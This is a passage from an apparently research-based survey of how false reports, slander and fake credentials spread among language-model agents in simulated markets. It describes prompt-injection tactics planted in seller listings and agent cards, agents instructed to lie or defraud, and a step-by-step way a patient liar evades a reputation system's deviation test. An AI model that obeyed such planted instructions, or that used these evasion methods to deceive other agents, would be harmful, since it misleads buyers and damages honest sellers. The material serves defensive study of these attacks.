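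In a follow-up with GPT-5.5, the liar gave its testimony and left before the discussion. The remaining four agents found the truth in 37 of 120 runs, compared with 93 of 120 when the departing agent had said nothing relevant. The liar did about as much damage when it stayed and argued. In the last round of the runs with a lie, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 endorsed it.

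The honest agents had no reason to drop the story when its author left, because the testimony was still on a shared board and nothing had shown it to be false. It also fit some of what they had seen. Mason, for example, saw the turnip go into the bottle but missed the last move, so his truthful report made Hannah's lie more believable.

The experiment also made the lie very hard to refute. Yan and colleagues checked that every deceptive story left exactly two consistent accounts, one in which the liar was unreliable and one in which the honest witness was. An agent that hadn't seen the last move could not tell from the record which account was right, so "unknown" was arguably its best answer. The fall in correct majorities therefore overstates how gullible the agents were. The rise in majorities for the liar's location, from 4% to 43%, is better evidence that agents made a mistake.

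This also explains the results when Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the events. Observers who only read the finished discussion reached the truth in 32 runs, compared with 31 for the participants, but chose the liar's location in only 18 runs, compared with 51. When observers joined the discussion, majorities for the liar's location fell by 90%, but correct majorities fell too. The observers cited both accounts and rarely endorsed either. This made the group more cautious, but because the observers had no new evidence, they could not help it find the right answer.

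### When agents can publish and search

In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents memories and a small simulated web. Each network had five honest agents and one fabricator told to promote a false claim. All 540 claims involved something that doesn't exist, such as an Amazon division called Project Bindweed. In each of ten rounds, the agents searched the web, read their neighbors' messages, said whether they accepted the claim, and updated their memories. The fabricator published a supporting article every round, as did any honest agent that accepted the claim.

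After the last round, Yu and colleagues asked the agents for three recommendations in the relevant category. They did this for the 260 claims where such a question made sense. The table gives results for six of the ten models, averaged over three network layouts except in the last column.

| Model | Accepted the claim when asked alone | Accepted it after ten rounds | Recommended the invented item |
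|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 35.1% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 39.9% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 50.4% | 35.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.0% | 68.7% | 45.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 88.1% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 94.5% | 75.8% |

A model's answer when asked alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will accept in a network. Some of this acceptance is reasonable, since no web page contradicted the claims at the start and companies do release unfamiliar products. But the Qwen models also accepted 82% of the claims that Yu and colleagues had classed as impossible. They accepted 98% of the most plausible claims, and an ordinary complaint about a seller would be highly plausible.

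False reports spread mainly through search. With Qwen3-8B, a small model, acceptance was 85% when agents could only search, 28% when they could only talk to each other, and 7% when they had only their memories. Stopping honest agents from publishing lowered acceptance only from 84% to 83%, because the fabricator's own articles were enough. A false report can spread without many agents repeating it if it appears where they all look, and the same would be true of text that a seller plants in its own listing.

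The fabricator's skill may also matter. When the fabricator ran on Qwen3-8B instead of the same model as its listeners, acceptance in fully connected networks fell from 47% to 10% for Claude Opus 5 listeners and from 52% to 31% for GPT-5.5 listeners. The comparison is rough because the mixed-model networks were tested on only 100 of the claims.

Yu and colleagues also silenced the fabricator halfway through, leaving its articles and the agents' memories in place. Five rounds later, acceptance of its claims had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. They ran this test only on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't clear that stronger models would hold on to the claims as firmly.

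### Five copies of one report

At first, one of the agents in this study, running on Claude Sonnet 5, noticed that only one article mentioned Project Bindweed and said it was uncertain. In the next round it found two such articles, called them "two independent sources", and accepted the claim. Both articles originated with the fabricator, since nobody else had any information about the division. The agent then published a third article, in which it told readers that the evidence had grown substantially.

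This error is called double counting. Suppose a buying agent thinks a seller is equally likely to be honest or a cheat, and that any report about the seller has a 65% chance of being right. Each independent complaint multiplies the odds that the seller is a cheat by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. One complaint therefore raises the probability to 65%, and five raise it to 96%, or odds of 22 to 1. But if one agent complained and four others repeated the complaint, the probability should still be 65%. Repeated complaints also distort the Beta score. A single complaint lowers the honest translation seller's score from 0.75 to 0.69, but five copies lower it to 0.53.

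Reports can also be partly dependent, for example when several agents read the same document and each makes some mistakes of its own. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for numerical estimates with normally distributed errors. If the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five reports are worth five when ρ is 0, one when ρ is 1, and about 1.7 when ρ is 0.5. In the last case, no number of reports is ever worth more than two.

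Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, calls a new report Z an "epistemic Sybil" if I(Θ; Z | R) = 0, meaning it adds no information about the truth Θ beyond the reports R already in hand. Such a report may use different words and come from a different, entirely honest agent. Bara tested the effect with more than 20,000 calls to a language model that extracted information from invented documents. A program combined the extracted reports as if they were independent and calculated a range that should contain the true value. The range contained it 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document, because the program became overconfident.

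Discarding reports that look alike is an unreliable defense against false gossip, because similar wording is a poor guide to a common origin. Two customers who were cheated in the same way may write nearly identical complaints, and one agent can write the same complaint in five styles. When Bara changed only how reports were presented, a duplicate filter's estimate of the number of distinct groups changed by 1.4 on average, but it changed by only 0.04 when the true number of sources changed fourfold. Bara also proves that no method that uses only the reports can reliably separate copies from real confirmation.

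Voting doesn't reliably stop false reports, because the voters may all be relying on the same evidence. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

Another option is to tell an agent to count each source only once. Shao and colleagues tested this with six reports, three from each of two sources, and compared the models' answers with the exact probability. The rule is exactly right when a source's reports are copies, but it discards good evidence when they are separate observations with independent errors. In the second case, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were almost exactly right without the instruction, then followed it perfectly and got worse. GPT-6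 Luna's answers improved, though it often failed to follow the rule. Similarly, if a customer reports on three separate deals, counting that customer once would discard two of the reports.

Shao and colleagues told the models how strongly the reports depended on each other. An agent that hears gossip usually has to guess.

### From facts to reputations

The false message in the mining settlement, the moved objects and the invented products all involve claims about facts. Much of what these experiments found should also apply to reputation, because an agent can store, repeat and double count "this seller cheated" just as easily as "this wristband exists".

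Slander may be easier to resist in some ways. The accused seller can deny it, and past customers have first-hand evidence that the seller is honest, whereas nobody in the experiment by Yu and colleagues had first-hand evidence about Project Bindweed. But mistakes caused by slander are harder to notice. The mining settlement refused all 5,455 attempts to act on the nonexistent batch, which made the mistake visible. A buying agent that believes a false complaint goes elsewhere, so it never has the dealings that would correct its mistake. Even a little doubt is enough to lose the sale if another seller offers the same service at the same price. Observers who turn false belief into uncertainty therefore might not help the victim much.

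*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) studied claims that agents made about their own plans rather than about each other. Twenty agents running on GPT-5 mini built up industry and armies, attacked their neighbors, and drew on a shared biosphere whose collapse would end the game for everybody. The prompt misled them into thinking they could restore the biosphere. Each turn, an agent could announce whether it would attack next turn and whom.

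The agents' announcements didn't match their next moves in 44% of cases when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and in 65% when it did. Most mismatches were threats the agents didn't carry out or attacks on a different target than the one they had named. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases. Bhandary and colleagues count every mismatch as a lie, so their figures may include agents that changed their minds when the situation changed.

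In some runs, each agent also saw a summary of how often its neighbors' past announcements had matched their actions. The share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 40% to 54% when agents were not allowed to lie, and from 46% to 61% when they were. The share of runs ending in collapse fell from 13% to zero. Agents lied about as often as before, although they broke promises of peace, which was already rare, even less often. A record of past honesty can therefore help a group without making its members more honest. But the game's program compiled this record and no agent could falsify it, so the experiment shows that accurate reputations are valuable but doesn't test how well agents handle false ones.

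*Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026) has a similar limit. Its GPT-5.1 agents played repeated games of Avalon, in which some players secretly work against the rest, and kept notes about each other between games. Each game ended with every player's role revealed, so the agents could write their notes knowing who had played which role.

Another set of runs in the mining settlement provides some evidence about false accusations. Saboteurs secretly weakened the supports in a mine, and a tribunal had to decide why it later collapsed. The tribunal could use tool marks and the inhabitants' stored beliefs, for instance about poor maintenance. When the marks were unreadable, it blamed an innocent inhabitant in 60 of 102 cases. Without access to the beliefs, it left all 102 cases unexplained. First-hand knowledge was more helpful. When Marsden and colleagues gave one inhabitant a true first-hand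 memory of the sabotage, the tribunal named the right culprit in 16 of 107 cases and never named the wrong one on that inhabitant's word.

### Corrections and records of origin

Yu and colleagues tested four defenses on networks of Qwen3-8B agents. Without any defense, acceptance of the false claim was 84%. Adding a reminder to the prompt that agents should judge for themselves lowered it only to 80%, and labeling genuine web pages as official lowered it only to 83%. Specific corrections after the claim had spread worked better. Acceptance fell to 57% with an article refuting the claim and to 28% with a platform notice sent to every honest agent.

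Both corrections require someone who knows the claim is false. Yu and colleagues knew because they had invented it. A platform would have to investigate a complaint about a seller, and the seller's denial proves little because a dishonest seller would deny it too.

Other remedies record where a claim came from. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a message format that keeps each claim separate from its source, evidence, level of support, and the agents that have passed it on. When claims passed through five agents in turn, the format preserved their meaning and led to fewer unsupported additions than plain text. It doesn't check whether claims are true or stop false ones from spreading.

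The experiment with the moved objects shows that such records may do little against a lying witness. Yan and colleagues had the agents record their testimony on cards that separated direct observations from messages they had received. A summary of an agent's earlier cards didn't count as new evidence, and for the second round of discussion, the researchers told the agents to check whether their sources were independent. These rules guard against double counting, but the lie still prevailed in many runs because the liar could present it as a direct observation.

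Records of origin worked much better in the mine tribunal. Marsden and colleagues added a rule that made each warning sign carry the reading it had replaced, so that a sudden change would prompt a closer look for tool marks. False blame fell from 44 of 107 verdicts to 4, correct verdicts rose from 35 to 75, and the number of unexplained cases stayed at 28. The settlement kept these records, so they did not depend on a witness's honesty. When Marsden and colleagues later removed most of the records, false blame rose again, but the tribunal reached just as many verdicts as before, so the problem was not visible in the total.

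*From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes a stricter approach that splits each message into individual claims, links them in a graph of which claims depend on which, and keeps unverified claims out of the information that agents treat as trusted. This could stop a false complaint about a seller the first time an agent makes it. It could also hold back the first true warning about a cheat, because that warning starts as one agent's unverified claim.

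## Fake credentials, impersonation and planted text when an agent chooses a counterpart

The false reports in the experiments so far came from other agents. An agent choosing a counterpart also reads what the candidates wrote about themselves, and sometimes about each other. In its listing, the dishonest translation seller might claim an award it never won, use the name of a respected translation agency it has no connection with, or instruct any AI agent reading the page to buy from it and stop looking.

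The award is a false statement, which the agent may weigh as evidence. The agency's name is a borrowed identity, which works if the agent mistakes the seller for a business it already trusts. The sentence addressed to AI agents is a prompt injection, which is text planted where a language model will read it, in the hope that the model will follow it as an instruction. Each can win the sale, but they call for different defenses. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) lists identity and injection as separate categories in its catalogue of 193 threats.

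### Why good judgment doesn't stop an injected instruction

An agent can judge a doubtful claim by asking how often bad sellers make it too. Suppose half of all translation sellers are good, and 60% of the good ones display an award. If 50% of the bad ones also display an award, because anyone can type one into a listing, then seeing an award multiplies the odds that a seller is good by 60/50, which raises the probability only from 50% to 55%. Now suppose the agent counts only awards it finds on the awarding body's own website, where 60% of good sellers but only 5% of bad ones are listed. Finding an award there multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the probability from 50% to 92%.

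Prompt injection bypasses this calculation. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the seller's listing as text in the same input, and it has to work out which parts to follow and which only to read. If it follows instructions planted in the listing, it may buy from the seller without comparing any evidence, even if it is good at judging awards. More capable models may notice planted instructions more often, but a designer who relies on this needs the model to catch every one. It is safer to limit the damage as well, for instance with ordinary software that blocks any payment above a set amount until a person approves it.

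Defenses against injection don't catch false statements. A program that copies only the price, delivery time and awards from each listing would drop a planted sentence but keep an invented award.

### Microsoft's simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tried both kinds of manipulation in a market Microsoft built to study agents. Assistant agents shopped on behalf of customers, and service agents sold on behalf of businesses. An assistant could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive order proposals and pay. The businesses were all fictional, with Mexican restaurants in one set of runs and contractors in another. The markets had either 33 customers and 99 businesses or 100 customers and 300 businesses.

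Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An order was worth a fixed amount to the customer if it met every requirement and nothing otherwise, and the customer paid the price either way. The market had no ratings or purchase histories, so an assistant couldn't check a business's claims about itself against earlier customers' experience.

Dishonest businesses put their manipulation in the descriptions that assistants saw in the search results. Bansal and colleagues compared five tactics with an honest description:

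| Tactic | What the business added |
|---|---|
| Authority | Invented awards and certifications |
| Social proof | Invented reviews and customer numbers |
| Loss aversion | Frightening claims about competitors' hygiene |
| Basic injection | An instruction to choose this business |
| Strong injection | A fake emergency notice accusing named competitors and telling agents to avoid them |

The first two tactics are self-promotion, and loss aversion is slander. The strong injection combines slander with an instruction.

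The researchers then measured how many payments, out of a possible three, went to the manipulating business on average:

| Model | Invented credentials, popularity or warnings | Injected instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost no effect | Almost no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Usually under 1 payment | Usually under 1 payment |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Usually under 1 payment | 1.6 payments with the strong version in the restaurant market |
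| GPT-4o | More payments than with an honest description | Often all payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B | More payments, especially with authority and social proof | Often all payments |
| Qwen3-4B | More payments, especially with authority and social proof | Often all payments |

A seventh model, Qwen3-14B, was so bad at completing purchases that its results reveal little about manipulation.

Gemini 2.5 Flash shows that a model can resist false claims but still be vulnerable to planted instructions. It was hard to sway with invented awards or scare stories, yet the strong injection worked on it fairly often. Because that injection contained both an instruction and accusations, the assistant may have followed the instruction, or it may have believed the accusations and avoided the accused restaurants, as a cautious person might. The basic injection is a cleaner test because it contained an instruction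 but no accusation.

Low payments also don't prove that a model recognized the lies. An assistant that ignores all awards will ignore the fake ones too, and none of the tactics involved a genuine award that a good assistant should have considered.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and AI companies have since replaced them with much more capable ones, so GPT-4o's weakness is poor evidence about the agents people use now.

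### Buying before comparing

When several businesses in the same market sent proposals, assistants overwhelmingly accepted the one that arrived first, a result that may matter more for reputation. First proposals won 60% to 100% of the time, while third proposals often had win rates near zero. The most balanced result was in the contractor market, where GPT-4.1 chose the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

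A dishonest seller can win over such a buyer just by replying quickly, without faking an award. An honest rival's excellent record doesn't help if the agent pays before looking at it.

Telling agents to look at more businesses may not fix this. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 4% with GPT-4o. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists brought more poor proposals early on, which the assistants accepted.

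### How a self-description can win the job

Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google announced in 2025, uses agent cards to describe what an agent does and where to reach it. An orchestrator, an agent that assigns tasks to others, can read these cards to choose an agent for a task. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) classifies the ways an attacker can exploit this. A card can exaggerate an agent's abilities, contain instructions for the orchestrator, or give an address that sends the work somewhere unintended.

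The tone of an agent's card can decide whether it is chosen. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested GPT-4 and another model on tasks such as booking a flight. The models picked the agent with the more positive description about 98% of the time. Whether the card gave a local web address or a random one made almost no difference. When the descriptions were similar in tone, the models still picked the more positive one 84% of the time. In other trials, they chose the agent with the longer description in 90% of cases and the one with the shorter name in 97%.

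If two agents seem equally suitable, choosing the one with the warmer description is a harmless way to break the tie. But a preference this strong could let a seller win nearly every sale by rewriting one sentence, without saying anything false. GPT-4 is an old model, so newer orchestrators may behave differently.

### False claims in a market with newer models

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models in a simulated second-hand market. It measured whether dishonest sellers could complete their deals, not how far each tactic shifted a buyer's choice, so its results aren't directly comparable with Microsoft's.

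The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents running on a single model (GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-5.4-mini). They then copied each market and ran it for another week with a model under test controlling 20 of the agents. These agents kept their possessions and trading histories. Some received ordinary instructions, others faced deadlines, and the rest were told to exploit other traders.

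Wang and colleagues found that under ordinary instructions, 15% of the deals that the tested sellers agreed with a buyer went through even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When the sellers were told to exploit others, the share was 33% on average and 56% for GPT-5.4. These orders also raised average weekly earnings from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers never had.

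Buyers couldn't inspect items that sellers shipped, so these figures don't show that every buyer was gullible. Even a very careful agent would often have had little information to judge by. The platform's method of recording deals is more worrying for reputation. It marks a deal as complete once both sides confirm it, whether or not the buyer received the promised item, so a fraudulent sale can add a successful deal to the seller's record.

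A platform can easily check some lies in this market, such as a seller's boast of hundreds of five-star reviews when its profile shows none, but it may have no way to find out whether a product is really organic. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* tested a penalty that cuts a seller's reputation and sales when it makes unsupported claims. The selling agents removed those claims, and with all four models, customers and sellers did better overall than under any other policy tested. The penalty would do little about an injected instruction, which doesn't have to claim anything.

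### When a trusted agent repeats a planted claim

Many buyers will never read the seller's listing themselves. Suppose the buying agent instead asks a comparison service that has given it good advice for years. The service's agent reads the dishonest seller's listing and describes the seller as "award-winning" in its summary. The buying agent hears about the award from a source it trusts, with no sign that the seller made it up.

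The comparison service has an honest record and didn't mean to deceive anyone. But its record reflects the quality of its past recommendations, and the buying agent may wrongly assume that the service also checked the award. Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar weakness in chains of agents, where one agent takes information from an untrusted source and the next assumes it is valid. They compiled their catalogue of threats with the help of generative AI and an expert reviewer, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

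A trusted intermediary can also make an injection harder to detect. If the comparison agent obeys an instruction hidden in the listing, the buying agent receives a false recommendation that looks ordinary and comes from a reputable source. A filter that looks for planted instructions will not catch it, because the recommendation does not contain the instruction.

The comparison service could reduce this risk by separating what it has checked from what sellers say about themselves. That would help only if buying agents pay attention to the difference, and the agents in Kwon's memory tests treated claims the same way regardless of source. It would also help to run the part that reads listings separately from the part that ranks sellers, because an instruction in one listing could then not directly affect the ranking.

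If the translation is bad, the buying agent may blame the comparison service as well as the seller, in which case the seller would have damaged the service's reputation to make one sale.

### Bots that borrow a known agent's name

Attackers already use the names of well-known AI agents on the web. A program that visits a website usually identifies itself with a line of text called a user-agent string, which can contain any name. Some websites exempt familiar AI crawlers, which collect pages for AI companies, from their limits on unknown bots. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* found that a significant portion of requests using the names of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity bots came from outside those companies' infrastructure.

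Many impostors look for secrets that websites have left exposed. Fastly's *AI Bot Cosplay* counted more than six million requests that posed as AI crawlers while searching for private files. Ahmed (2026), in *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials*, reported on a scanner that used the names of OpenAI and Claude crawlers, among others. Cequence's *AI Agent Impersonation* attributed that scanning campaign to a single actor.

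In one case from October 2026, bots impersonated a consumer agent instead of a crawler. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reported that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week under the name of a widely used AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The bots were trying stolen usernames and passwords, an attack known as credential stuffing.

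The figures come from Cequence, which sells protection against such bots and so benefits when the threat looks serious. They are counts from its own customers rather than from a survey of the web. They appear to originate in a joint report with the consulting firm KPMG, which Cequence advertises under the headline that credential-stuffing bots "masquerade as legitimate agents".

The fake visits came to about one and a half times all the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week. Even if every genuine visit had come from the impersonated agent, about 60% of the visits under its name would have been attacks. A website operator who judged visitors by name alone would conclude that this agent was mostly a criminal tool. Impersonation can therefore damage an agent's reputation as slander does, even when nobody files a false report.

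The case is limited as evidence about how agents choose counterparts, because it involved a website deciding how to treat a visitor, and the visitor wanted to break into accounts, not make a sale. It shows that attackers consider a known agent's name worth using, but every attempt returned an error, so there is no evidence that the name got them in.

Genuine agents can be hard to identify too. Pogorelec also described traffic that appeared at a large telecom company the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent in September. It grew to between 19,000 and 32,000 requests a day, which included signing in, reviewing bills and adding devices to shopping carts. The traffic looked like people using a normal desktop browser until that browser received an update. Human customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic switched almost completely within 48 hours,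 as if one operator had updated all of its browsers at once. The company monitored the traffic but let it continue.

Cequence recommends judging visitors by their behavior instead of their names. This works well for detecting bots whose only activity is failed sign-ins. It is much less useful to the buying agent, because a dishonest seller can behave normally until it has the money.

### What a signed identity proves

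Digital signatures are a better way to check a name. An operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its agent signs each message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can verify that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. The receiver also needs a reliable way to learn whose public key it is, because an impostor could publish one under somebody else's name.

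If the operator of the impersonated agent had signed all the agent's requests, the marketplace could have rejected the 414,210 fake visits without studying the visitors' behavior. Signatures would also have kept the attackers' conduct off the real agent's record. In a market, signatures link each seller to its own history, good or bad.

Few agents provide a verified identity yet. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions seen by the security company Arkose Labs between July and September 2026 included no verified identity. A website that refused every unverified agent would therefore turn away almost all legitimate ones. It could instead treat unverified agents as strangers and reject only those that claim a name whose owner is known to sign everything.

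A signature can show who wrote a statement, but not whether it is true. The dishonest seller can validly sign a listing that contains its false claim about the award. Similarly, a signature on an agent card can reveal that someone altered the card after its owner signed it, for instance by changing the address, but it doesn't protect against an owner who lied in the first place. If the awarding body signs the award, the seller can no longer invent one in that body's name, though it could still set up an awarding body of its own.

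A signature also doesn't show that an agent was acting on its operator's wishes. If a planted instruction takes control of the comparison service's agent, the agent will sign its bad recommendation with its genuine key. The same problem arises with payments, as in a Google protocol mentioned by Bansal and colleagues in which agents use cryptographically signed "mandates". A valid signature on a payment can help establish who authorized it, but not whether the agent chose the seller for a good reason.

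Signatures also don't show how many separate operators there are, since one operator can hold any number of keys. Even when a signed complaint about the honest translation seller comes from a real, separate customer, the signature shows only who made it, and the buying agent still has to decide how far to believe it.

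## Weighting reports by the reliability of the witness

An agent that hears a complaint about a seller can keep a record of how reliable each witness has been and use it to decide how much weight to give the complaint. This record has to be separate from the witness's business record, because an agent that translates well may still lie about its rivals.

The agent rarely finds out whether a report was true, so it usually has to judge witnesses by whether their reports agree with other evidence, such as its own experience or the reports of other witnesses.

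### Trusting a witness, or checking its report

*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme of this kind for language-model agents that solve problems together. The system, RAPS, borrows its rules from ad-hoc networks, in which devices relay each other's messages without central control and some misbehave.

Each agent keeps three ratings of every other agent it deals with. One covers conduct that it has checked itself, another covers the other agent's reliability as a witness, and the last is an overall reputation that combines first-hand evidence with reports. Like the Beta score, each rating consists of a good count and a bad count that both start at 1, and the score is good / (good + bad). (Li and colleagues count misbehavior, so a high rating is bad in their paper. The formulas below are turned around so that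 high is good.)

When new evidence arrives, the agent multiplies both counts by a decay factor λ and then adds 1 to the appropriate one. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.9. At that rate, if a rating is built only on an agent's own checks, its two counts never total more than 10, so old conduct fades fairly quickly.

The agent handles second-hand reports as follows:

1. It asks a few witnesses that have recently dealt with the counterpart for their first-hand counts. Honest witnesses therefore don't pass on rumors, which reduces double counting.
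2. It measures how far each report lies from its own current view:

   deviation = |witness's score − own score| / √(witness's variance + own variance)

   The variance of a rating is score × (1 − score) / (good + bad + 1), so it shrinks as evidence accumulates.
3. If the deviation is at least δ, a fixed tolerance, the report fails this "deviation test" and the witness gets a bad mark. Otherwise the witness gets a good mark.
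4. It accepts the report if the witness is already trusted or if the report passed the test. (The inequality for trusted witnesses appears to be printed the wrong way around in the paper, but the text makes the intention clear.)
5. It adds an accepted report to its overall rating at a discount ω, which lies between 0 and 1:

   good ← good + ω × witness's good count

   bad ← bad + ω × witness's bad count

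The discount limits the influence of each witness, but not their combined influence. If ω is 0.2, five identical reports from five trusted witnesses have the same effect as one report at full weight.

### How the test silences a true warning

Suppose a buying agent has used the honest translation seller ten times, with eight good results and two bad ones. The buyer's counts are 9 and 3, for a score of 0.75. A witness now reports counts of 2 and 8, for a score of 0.20. Li and colleagues don't give their values for δ and ω, so this example uses δ = 2.5 and ω = 0.2.

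The scores differ by 0.55 and the square root in the formula is 0.17, so the deviation is 3.2 and the report fails the test. The buying agent's score for the seller stays at 0.75. Adding the report at full weight would have cut the score to 0.50, and adding it at a discount would have cut it to 0.67. Rejecting the report is the right result if it is slander.

But the witness may be telling the truth, for example if the seller has just started delivering unchecked machine output and the witness was one of the first customers affected. The buying agent still rejects the warning and gives the witness a bad mark, which lowers a new witness's rating from 0.50 to 0.32. The buying agent would have to receive three bad translations itself before the same report passed the test, or two if its old evidence fades at a λ of 0.9.

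A higher tolerance would let through both this warning and the identical slander, because the test compares only the numbers, which are the same in both.

The outcome also depends on how much evidence each side has. If the buying agent's 0.75 came from only two good deals and the witness's 0.20 from three bad ones, the deviation would be 2.2 and the report would pass. An agent with no experience of the seller starts at 0.50 with so much uncertainty that no report can deviate by more than about 1.7. At this tolerance, the test therefore does not protect an agent choosing a translator for the first time.

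Such an agent can even end up rejecting the truth because it heard the slander first. If the first four reports it hears all give the false value of 0.20, its estimate falls to 0.26. A truthful report of 0.75 from a customer with ten past deals then fails the test, and the agent gives the truthful customer the bad mark.

### Two ways around the test

The exception for trusted witnesses is meant to let agents accept surprising reports. A buying agent would accept the warning about the translator if it came from a witness with a good record. But a witness earns that record by agreeing with the listener, which a liar can also do. Suppose a witness needs a rating of 0.8 to count as trusted. After nine reports that agree with the listener, its rating stays above 0.8 even when the tenth deviates, so it can slander one seller and be believed.

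A more patient liar can avoid failing the test at all. In the example above, a report of 0.30 based on the same amount of evidence just passes, and at a discount of 0.2 it lowers the buying agent's score from 0.75 to 0.69. A report of 0.25 then passes and lowers the score to 0.63, and one of 0.21 lowers it to 0.58. By now the original 0.20 is within the tolerance. The liar has also earned a good mark for every step. (This assumes that the buying agent makes no purchases of its own in the meantime and that its counts don't fade.)

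### What the RAPS experiments tested

Li and colleagues tested RAPS on 153 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. They instructed some agents to lie and measured how often the group's final answer was correct:

| Truthful agents | Lying agents | Correct with reputation | Correct without reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| 4 | 1 | 87.6% | 83.7% |
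| 3 | 2 | 84.3% | 69.3% |
| 2 | 3 | 83.0% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 86.3% | 53.6% |

RAPS still worked when 60% of the agents were liars, the highest share tested, so the experiment didn't reach a point where it failed. A single model answering alone got 81.7%, so a group could nearly match the worst result with reputation just by ignoring everyone but one honest agent.

The liars gave wrong answers, but they didn't make false reports about each other. The other agents caught them by having a language model check each answer they received. The paper's pseudocode has no step for collecting witness reports. These results are good evidence for checking work first-hand, but they provide little evidence on whether the deviation test stops slander.

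### Checking today's answer before trusting the record

A good record can't show that an agent has started lying today. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem for debates, in which several agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers. In one example, the agents have to find the center of a circle. Seven correctly answer (3, −1), but three with excellent records answer (3, 1). If the program weights votes by past performance and gives each of the three more than 7/3 the weight of each of the others, the wrong answer wins.

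MiniRep observes the question, the answers and which agents run on the same underlying model. It never sees the correct answer. It gives each answer a quality score, normally based one-quarter on agreement with other answers and three-quarters on the opinion of a small language model trained to recognize correct ones. Another small model looks for signs of manipulation, such as a false claim that everyone agrees, and contributes to a risk score. MiniRep then adjusts each agent's weight:

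new weight = past weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

An answer whose quality is 0.4 below the median thus loses 70% of its weight even if it carries no risk. MiniRep further cuts the weight of answers that it blocks and of agents that it has recently caught. It also limits the combined weight of agents that share a model. Three equally weighted copies together get 1.11 times the weight of one. This limit requires a reliable registry of which agent runs on which model, and it does not restrict an operator that uses several models.

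In every test, three of the ten agents were dishonest. Zhang and colleagues tried seven kinds of attack. In one, the dishonest agents all gave the same wrong answer, and in another, they behaved honestly for 30 questions before they attacked. For each task, the table shows average scores over 112 combinations of attack, models and choice of dishonest agents.

| Task | Majority vote, attacked | Best other method, attacked | MiniRep, attacked | MiniRep, no attack |
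|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 43.8% | 54.4% (Beta score) | 62.0% | 66.8% |
| Programming | 51.8% | 77.9% (EigenTrust) | 78.2% | 77.8% |
| Labeling emotions, exact match | 10.7% | 19.6% (Beta score) | 21.2% | 21.8% |
| Labeling emotions, partial credit | 27.9% | 34.9% (Beta score) | 33.9% | 34.4% |

(EigenTrust is a reputation method from file-sharing networks.) MiniRep was far ahead only in mathematics, and even there attacks hurt it more than the Beta score, lowering its result by 4.8 percentage points compared with 0.9. Its lead came mainly from choosing better answers even without attacks, when it scored 11.5 points higher than the Beta score.

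MiniRep was also poor at identifying attackers, flagging only about 35% of the attacking answers in mathematics and about 10% in programming. But its small language model rated about 98% of the attacking mathematics answers as poor, so they carried less weight anyway. The model also rated almost half of the other answers as poor, though some of those were wrong too. This approach suits mathematics, where a reader can often find the error in an answer. It would help much less with a complaint about a late translation, because the text of the complaint doesn't show whether the translation was late.

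Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the share of dishonest agents, so the share at which MiniRep fails is unknown. It would probably do worse above 30%, because it flags at most three of ten answers as suspicious, a limit chosen to match the number of attackers. With four attackers, at least one would go unflagged. The tests also skipped the discussion stage of the debates, so the dishonest agents had no chance to persuade the honest ones.

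### Penalties when nobody knows the truth

A marketplace often can't check claims even as well as MiniRep checks mathematics. The penalty in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* led selling agents to drop unsupported claims. It depends only on the share of a seller's customers who complain. Some misled customers never do, and some satisfied customers complain by mistake.

Each seller has a rating r between 0 and 1. In every round, the rating recovers part of the way towards 1 and then loses

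penalty = c × (1 + k × r) × max(0, complaint rate − τ)

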